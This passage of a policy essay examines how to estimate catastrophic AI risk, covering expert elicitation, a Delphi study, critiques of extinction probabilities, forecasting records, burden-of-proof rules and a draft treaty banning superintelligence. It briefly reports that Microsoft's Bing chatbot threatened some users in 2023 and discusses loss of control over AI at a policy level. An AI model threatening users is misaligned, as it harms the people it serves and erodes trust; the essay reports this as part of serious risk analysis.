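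The formula is most useful as a warning, because nobody knows what value to use for the risk given a flawed argument. If that risk were 0.01% instead of 1%, the developer's estimate of one in a million would only double. For AI, the value will usually come from an expert's judgement.

### Asking experts properly

Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting, testing and combining experts' probability estimates. Versions differ, but a careful one goes roughly like this:

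1. The organisers define the event precisely enough that people could later agree on whether it had happened.
2. They choose experts with different backgrounds and ask them to declare their interests.
3. The experts answer test questions to which the organisers already know the answers.
4. Each expert privately estimates the quantity of interest, giving a low, a middle and a high value with reasons.
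5. The experts see one another's anonymous estimates and reasons, discuss them, and privately revise their own.
6. The organisers combine the final estimates and publish the spread along with the result.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of using test questions. For each question, an expert gives a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true answer. With 20 questions, about 18 of the true answers should fall inside the ranges. If only nine do, the expert is badly overconfident. An expert could include nearly every answer by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke's method also rewards narrow ones, though accuracy counts for more. The organisers then give more weight to experts who scored well, and can give none to those who did very badly.

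The test questions have to resemble the real ones. Organisers can ask a nuclear engineer to estimate how often a type of valve fails, then look up the answer. Good questions about AI are harder to find, but the laboratory trial with novices would have supplied one. Experts and forecasters expected about five times as many people with AI to complete the core tasks as actually did. When assessing biological risk, a panel could reasonably give more weight to the people whose estimates were closest.

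Experts can also estimate the parts of a risk instead of the whole. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do this for AI-assisted cyberattacks. In simplified form:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose there are 50 criminal groups, each making four attempts a year with a 5% chance of success, and that a successful attack does $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the chance of success, the expected damage rises to $40 million. These numbers are invented, but Murray and colleagues follow the same steps. They estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how much an AI system with a given benchmark score would change each factor. The experts give a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times,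 which produces a distribution of possible damage instead of a single figure.

People can check such a model against events, at least for cyberattacks. If it predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, something in the model is wrong. There is no comparable check for a permanent loss of control. Jackson and colleagues trace this kind of modelling to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors, which broke a meltdown into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. The method suits machines whose possible failures engineers can list in advance, but AI systems do open-ended work and can fail in ways that hide the error.

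### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to quantify many AI risks at once. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America.

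The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and from colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. The rest came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Every participant needed either two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

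Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters for each of the 24 risks ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards and once assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

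Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With them, it was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. These are four of the risks that experts rated most severe:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
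| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers are high, but "catastrophic" covers much more than extinction. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or very severe damage to things like democracy. The financial threshold was $10 billion in an early trial of the questionnaire, but the researchers raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. Experts who gave environmental harm a 12% chance even with safeguards may well have been thinking of financial losses.

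The figures are also averages, which a few extreme answers can raise a lot. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the average is 10.8%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. A panel should therefore publish the full distribution of estimates.

The 18 risks also should not be combined as if they were independent, because the categories overlap and one disaster could count under several of them. For example, an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn readers not to infer it.

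The biggest weakness is that the experts knew about AI risk but had no tested record as forecasters. People who volunteer for such a study may also worry more than their colleagues do. In separate forecasting tournaments, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Much of that gap probably reflects a stricter definition, since one tournament required 800 million deaths. On the IPCC's likelihood scale, even a 10% risk counts as "unlikely", but few governments would use that word without some explanation for a one-in-ten chance of losing a million people.

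### The case against extinction estimates

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that nothing justifies these estimates. A forecaster could justify an estimate with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and they find all of these missing. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

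An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from how often similar drivers have accidents. Statisticians call such a group a reference class. Human extinction by AI has no good reference class. People have proposed the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but we can learn little from either about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are and how much energy they release. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on what governments do, and no tested theory covers either.

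That leaves personal judgement, and the judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters, who have excellent records on political and economic questions, the median was 0.38%.

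Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record also cannot show whose estimate is better. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. G can overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, F and G agree on 99% of questions and score almost identically overall. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that F is better. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says an event is impossible if it then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to give a higher estimate.

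They add that people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and that people who already think the risk is high may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Averaging many estimates doesn't correct a bias that the forecasters share. They argue that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' numbers. This is a fair warning about headlines drawn from the Delphi study, although that study explains its methods and publishes its data.

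### What defenders say

One reply is that governments rarely have better probabilities for other unusual risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against launching, also without data from large statistical trials. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, disputed and partly based on experts' qualitative judgement, but governments still have to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice.

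The *Challenger* example is a good defence of using rough estimates, but the engineers understood the shuttle in detail and had seen damage on earlier flights to the part that later failed. Someone estimating the chance of extinction by AI has much less evidence to work from.

Another reply is that using a vague word instead of a number still involves guesswork. A minister who calls a risk "negligible" is also making an estimate, and people interpret such words very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, a claim no easier to test than the ones they criticise. They would answer that the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions, who have to justify their numbers first.

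Defenders of such probabilities also value changes in an estimate. Forecasters on the site Metaculus collectively put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Even someone who distrusted the exact figures could learn from the rise. Changes in AI risk estimates might be similarly informative if a panel asked the same people the same questions each year.

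The argument about F and G is also weaker than it looks. Telling them apart takes a hundred million forecasts because nearly all of those forecasts are about ordinary events, where F and G agree. A panel could ask only about rare events. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the events' average probability is then 1%, and a longer run with no events would show that G exaggerates. Detecting milder exaggeration might take a few thousand questions, which is a lot of work but possible.

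Skill at predicting rare events such as plane crashes and bank failures would not show that a forecaster's estimates of extinction are reliable, because nobody knows whether that skill carries over to AI. The more serious objection is that extinction from AI has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to calculate a frequency.

### How forecasters have done on AI

Forecasters do have a record on AI progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting milestones such as benchmark scores is reasonable. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

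The worst forecasting errors were in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that earlier that summer top forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at 5%.

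Not all forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Todd says events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. Todd also chose which forecasts to examine, so the count is a fair warning but does not come from a random sample.

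Most AI forecasters in this record underestimated how quickly capabilities would advance, which weakens the suspicion that they exaggerate everything to do with AI. It also gives a panel reason to be cautious about an expert consensus that some ability is decades away.

AI systems may soon do much of this forecasting. Alexander says they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions but underestimate AI progress. In tests about a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. A panel on AI risk would ask mainly conditional questions, so it can't assume that good scores on ordinary ones will carry over.

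### Predicting capabilities and predicting catastrophes

It is tempting to conclude that because forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, they have underestimated its dangers too. That doesn't follow, because a catastrophe takes more than a capable system:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(catastrophe if the capability exists)

Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that AI will be able to run a large cyberattack unaided by 2030. One gives such a system a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other gives it 0.1%. Counting only catastrophes that need this capability, their overall estimates are 18% and 0.09%, a 200-fold difference. Both forecasters would still get the same score on every benchmark result until 2030, because their capability forecasts are identical.

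The second factor depends on how attackers behave, how well defenders respond, and what governments do after early warnings. Forecasters get frequent feedback on capabilities but very little on these behaviors and responses. The feedback they do have shows errors in both directions. Forecasts for the trial with novices were far too high, while forecasts of test scores were generally too low. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on jobs or economic output, even though they underestimated the technology.

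A panel could start building the missing record by collecting forecasts of smaller harms. It might ask how many companies will report break-ins by AI agents next year, or how long people will need to stop a group of agents in a realistic exercise. The answers would arrive within a year or so, and would test forecasters' beliefs about defences and human reactions as well as AI abilities. Someone who did well on a hundred such questions could still be wrong about extinction, because a large disaster may involve things that small ones don't. But a panel would have a much better reason to listen to that person than to someone who had only predicted benchmark scores.

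## Who must prove what when the harm cannot be observed in advance

Even a panel with well-tested forecasters may only be able to give governments a wide range. Suppose it reports that the chance of a catastrophe from the next generation of AI systems is between 0.1% and 10%. Halting development would cost 20 units in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost 1,000. If a halt is sure to prevent the catastrophe, it is worth the cost when:

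P(catastrophe) × 1,000 > 20, or P(catastrophe) > 2%

The panel's range has values on both sides of 2%, so it doesn't determine whether to halt. The expected loss from going ahead is 1 unit at 0.1%, far less than the cost of a halt, but 100 units at 10%, five times that cost. Taking the middle of the range doesn't help, because the two common ways to find it favour different decisions. The ordinary average is about 5%, which favours a halt, while the geometric mean, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one, is 1% and favours going ahead.

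The 2% threshold also depends on the other numbers. If a halt only halves the risk, the threshold rises to 4%. If a halt means losing 2 units a year for 50 years instead of ten, the total loss is 100 units and the threshold is 10%. But many people would count human extinction as a loss of far more than 1,000 units. At 100,000 units the threshold falls to 0.02%, and even the panel's lowest estimate supports a halt. Scher and colleagues reason much like this. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

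The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It also determines what the panel has to find, so a lack of measurements is a serious problem for a panel under some burden-of-proof rules and a minor one under others.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and the United Nations panel both call the underlying problem the evidence dilemma, but they describe it a little differently. The report warns that governments that act too early may adopt measures that don't work and then find them hard to get rid of, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The panel emphasizes delay, saying that governments need evidence before they decide but may get it only after the chance to act has passed.

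The UN panel considers the dilemma serious but thinks it can be overcome. Its remedies, such as harder tests and monitoring after release, all produce evidence about existing systems, so they help assess unbuilt systems only to the extent that the findings also apply to them.

When the UN (2026) released the panel's report, Bengio said that "science currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee is enough to keep a ban in place if developers have to prove that AI is safe, but it does not help opponents if they have to prove that AI is harmful.

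### Three rules of proof

A treaty could use any of three rules, or a mixture of them.

| Rule | What the panel must find | Who loses if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of harm: restrict AI only after someone shows that it causes harm | That the harm has happened and that AI caused it | People exposed to the danger, because development continues |
| Proof of safety: forbid AI development until someone shows that it is safe | That the risk is below an acceptable level | Developers and everyone who would have benefited, because the ban stays |
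| Agreed sign: restrict AI when a measurable sign appears that governments chose in advance | Whether the sign has appeared | People exposed to the danger if the sign was a poor choice, because development continues |

Requiring proof of harm is reasonable when harms are limited and frequent, such as fraud with cloned voices, because governments can count the cases, try a remedy and see whether the number falls. It is a terrible rule for a catastrophe that can happen only once. The objection to an AI panel is right in this case, because the rule requires an observational record and none exists. The American commission that turned down the first petition against CFCs in 1975 applied something close to this rule, then reversed itself without waiting for a measured loss of ozone.

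Medicine already requires proof of safety. The UN panel contrasts AI with drugs and aircraft, which independent bodies assess by rigorous, standard methods. A drug company can also give a new medicine to a few volunteers first, so a dangerous drug should harm only a few people before the trial stops. There is no equally small trial of a system that might overpower its makers. If AI developers had to prove safety, a panel without measurements could still give an answer, but it may have to be "not shown to be safe" every year.

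An agreed sign might be a test score, a certain kind of incident, or the size of a training run. The panel only has to say whether the sign has appeared, which is much closer to what the seismologists did. The rule can also work between governments that disagree about the danger. A government that puts the risk at 0.1% may expect never to see the sign, so it gives up little by promising to act on it, and a government that puts the risk at 10% gets a commitment it could not otherwise have had.

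According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 AI companies published or updated voluntary plans in 2025 for managing risks as their models become more capable. The UN panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that they set those thresholds themselves and no one outside the companies verifies them.

Under this rule, the hard part is choosing the sign. A sign that appears at the same time as the harm is useless, and abilities can increase sharply from one model to the next. "No sign found" may mean that the panel looked and the sign was absent, or that the panel could not look. A treaty has to treat these cases differently. Otherwise, a developer who fears a bad result can avoid it by making the test difficult.

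The UN panel could not choose between these rules itself. Its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy, and deciding who should bear the risk of a mistake is a policy choice.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has drafted a treaty that combines these rules. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban governments from building superintelligence or letting anyone else build it. It defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A panel could perhaps show that a system lacks a skill needed to do this, but only the destruction of humanity would conclusively prove that a system meets the definition.

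The drafters would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. They therefore limit computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A new International Superintelligence Agency would enforce the limits.

| Operations in a training run | What the draft requires | If the agency does not respond |
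|---|---|---|
| Less than 10²² | Nothing | Training goes ahead |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | A report in advance, with the code and supervised access to the data | Training goes ahead after 30 days |
| More than 10²⁴ | No training, unless two-thirds of the agency's council approve an exception | The ban applies |

The burden of proof shifts to the developer as the training run gets bigger. In the middle range, the agency's silence counts as approval, though it can give notice that it needs more time. A developer who doesn't provide enough access to the data can lose permission, which deals with the problem of a panel that cannot see the data. Crossing the limit of 10²⁴ operations works like an agreed sign, and a developer who wants to go further must provide something close to proof of safety.

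Inspectors can check these limits because large training runs need a lot of hardware. The draft would require governments to put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. A faster run would need more chips, which are harder to hide.

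The drafters point out that numerical limits prevent arguments over the meaning of words, and cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The comparison works well for enforcement but less well for judging danger, because governments knew from experience what a 150-kiloton bomb could do, whereas nobody knows which AI abilities a given number of operations will produce.

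#### The presumption about intent

The draft also requires the treaty's members to assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without the agency's permission is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser does not have to prove what the developer intended or that the resulting system would have been dangerous.

This presumption has serious consequences because of another article in the draft. Members may respond to credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. Together, the two provisions could allow a government to bomb a data centre because of an unauthorised training run, without any evidence about the AI system itself. The response would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the agency's council would review it. Still, a government that thinks the drafters are wrong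 about the danger would accept a considerable risk by signing.

#### Limits that change in a hurry

A fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues report that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the draft's limit. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, a developer could legally match DeepSeek-V3 after one year, and a model that had originally taken 9 × 10²⁴ operations after two. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms and lets the agency change the limits.

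The agency's director-general can change a limit at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so its supporters must win a vote to keep it.

The result depends on who votes. In the original draft, the council has 15 members and can approve the change by a majority. In a later version, which MIRI's *Summary* describes, the council starts with only the United States and China and must be unanimous, so either country could end an emergency restriction after 30 days by refusing to approve it. The old limit would then apply again, and would permit more capable systems each year if algorithms kept improving. The later version is stricter about training runs in the middle range, which need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

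A scientific panel could help the agency with much of its work, which would be to count chips, inspect facilities and test the models that members are allowed to train. The panel would face the problem of harm that cannot be observed in advance again only when someone asked whether a new limit was low enough or whether the ban could end.

### When could a ban end?

The original draft has no end date and no conditions for resuming development. Its members would hold a review conference every three years. The drafters write that agreeing on how AI development should eventually continue would be especially difficult, and that governments can agree to stop without settling that question. A country may withdraw with a year's notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Other countries may still act against it if it later tries to build superintelligence.

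A public statement from October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the development will be safe and controllable and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised the statement, and more than 71,000 people have signed it. The early signatories were varied, and included Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once an adviser to President Trump (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

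The first condition is hard to meet because missing data makes both safety and danger hard to prove. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, a panel can't observe whether one behaves well or badly. Anyone who says that a panel without measurements cannot reach a credible finding of danger should also doubt that it can reach a credible finding of safety. Members of this kind of ban may therefore have no way to agree that the condition for lifting the ban has been met.

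The condition is even harder to meet if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that good behaviour in weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones. Someone who agrees with them could see decades of excellent test results and still be unconvinced.

It's also unclear what counts as "broad". On a panel of 40, five dissenters could keep the ban in place if "broad" meant 90%, but it would take 14 if it meant two-thirds. Whoever appointed the panel would have a lot of influence over the result, and governments that wanted to keep or end the ban would know this.

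*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises points on which AI researchers around the world agree. These points concern what safety researchers should work on, which is much easier to agree on than whether they have succeeded.

### What supporters of a ban reply

Supporters can accept all of this and still want the ban. They would say that nobody should build superintelligence if nobody can show it is safe, so a ban that continues for lack of proof is working as intended. Mistakenly banning superintelligence would also be less serious than mistakenly allowing it, because governments can lift a ban but cannot reverse human extinction.

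This is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, but it understates how hard it is for governments to find out that a ban is unnecessary and lift it, because the ban prevents the most direct observation. Meanwhile, the losses from the ban grow. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial uses of AI, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they expect less abuse than if the race to superintelligence continues. In the example above, a 50-year halt is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 10%, the top of the panel's range.

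Supporters also reply that scientists could meet the condition. Scher and colleagues suggest several grounds for lifting the restrictions:

- Researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
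- A single, globally monitored project develops the technology cautiously.

The first, third and fourth of these are at least partly observable, so they are more useful to a panel than a demand for consensus alone. In effect, they are agreed signs for ending a ban rather than starting one. But Scher and colleagues leave the details open, and the consensus about superintelligence faces the same difficulty as before.

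Scher and colleagues think that a five-year ban on superintelligence might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. They want an agreement that could last for decades because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Governments could still decide later that a shorter ban was acceptable.

They are more strongly opposed to waiting for clearer evidence before stopping. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, controlling training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control who runs the system, which would take more intrusive monitoring. By then, more chips would have spread around the world, and some governments might have built secret facilities. If this is right, waiting improves the evidence but makes a treaty harder to enforce.

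Some supporters have a reason that doesn't depend on the probability of disaster. *The perpetual technological cage*, by one of the signatories, argues that without a global consensus behind superintelligence, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. This is a claim about fairness, which a scientific panel could neither confirm nor refute. It fits the statement's demand for public support better than its demand for scientific consensus.

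In practice, a ban might end without either condition being met. Scher and colleagues admit that governments may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. A panel would then have to compare the two risks without having found either option safe.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

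Some researchers would require strong evidence for restrictions of this kind. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 others argue that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They warn that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They acknowledge that the science is limited, and they want more research on the risks and more transparency about how companies design and develop AI.

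They also want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it, as the laboratory trial with novices did. They call for a blueprint that matches possible policies to different conditions in society, which comes close to a set of agreed signs.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that setting a very high standard for it can make evidence harder to get. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Some effects of AI are also much easier to measure than others, and technology companies employ or fund many of the researchers. A government that relies only on existing evidence will therefore neglect some risks.

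Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation, as with tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take "no action" on smoking "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues see a similar demand in the debate over a Californian AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Members of Congress had opposed it partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Opposing the bill on those grounds means requiring proof of a harm that nobody would want to wait for.

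The history is a fair warning, but Casper and colleagues chose their four examples with hindsight, and in all of them the danger turned out to be real. A complete list would also include alarms that proved false or exaggerated, such as the forecast that smoke from Kuwait's oil wells would ruin harvests across Asia. A demand for more evidence looks like a delaying tactic when the danger is real and like good sense when it isn't, and governments don't know in advance which case they face.

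Most usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish between two types of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process regulation limits how they do it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. The paper accepts that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. Casper and colleagues think it is a reason against postponing process regulation, because rules that produce information are most valuable when there is little of it.

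They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They also defend using computing limits to trigger these duties. A badly chosen limit will make some companies do unnecessary paperwork. By the same reasoning, weak evidence can easily justify the reporting requirement in MIRI's draft treaty, but the treaty's ban on larger training runs needs a much stronger case.

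Casper and colleagues may be too quick to call the cost of paperwork negligible, since 15 sets of requirements could burden a small developer. Process rules also reveal only what companies already know, so they can't provide measurements of a system that doesn't exist.

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and the other researchers want a high standard of evidence for highly committal policies, and a duty to report incidents does not seem to be one. In 2025 the same researchers, with several others, recommended that governments require major companies to disclose more about safety, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers. They also acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had exploited scientific uncertainty. MIRI wants a far more drastic treaty than either camp does, but it suggests that the United States and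 China begin by tracking AI hardware and sharing limited information, and later tell each other about major training runs in advance.

All of them therefore have reasons to support rules that produce evidence. They would disagree about what to do if the evidence remained inconclusive, but they can still work on the same assessment. Bommasani and Casper are both in the International AI Safety Report's writing group.
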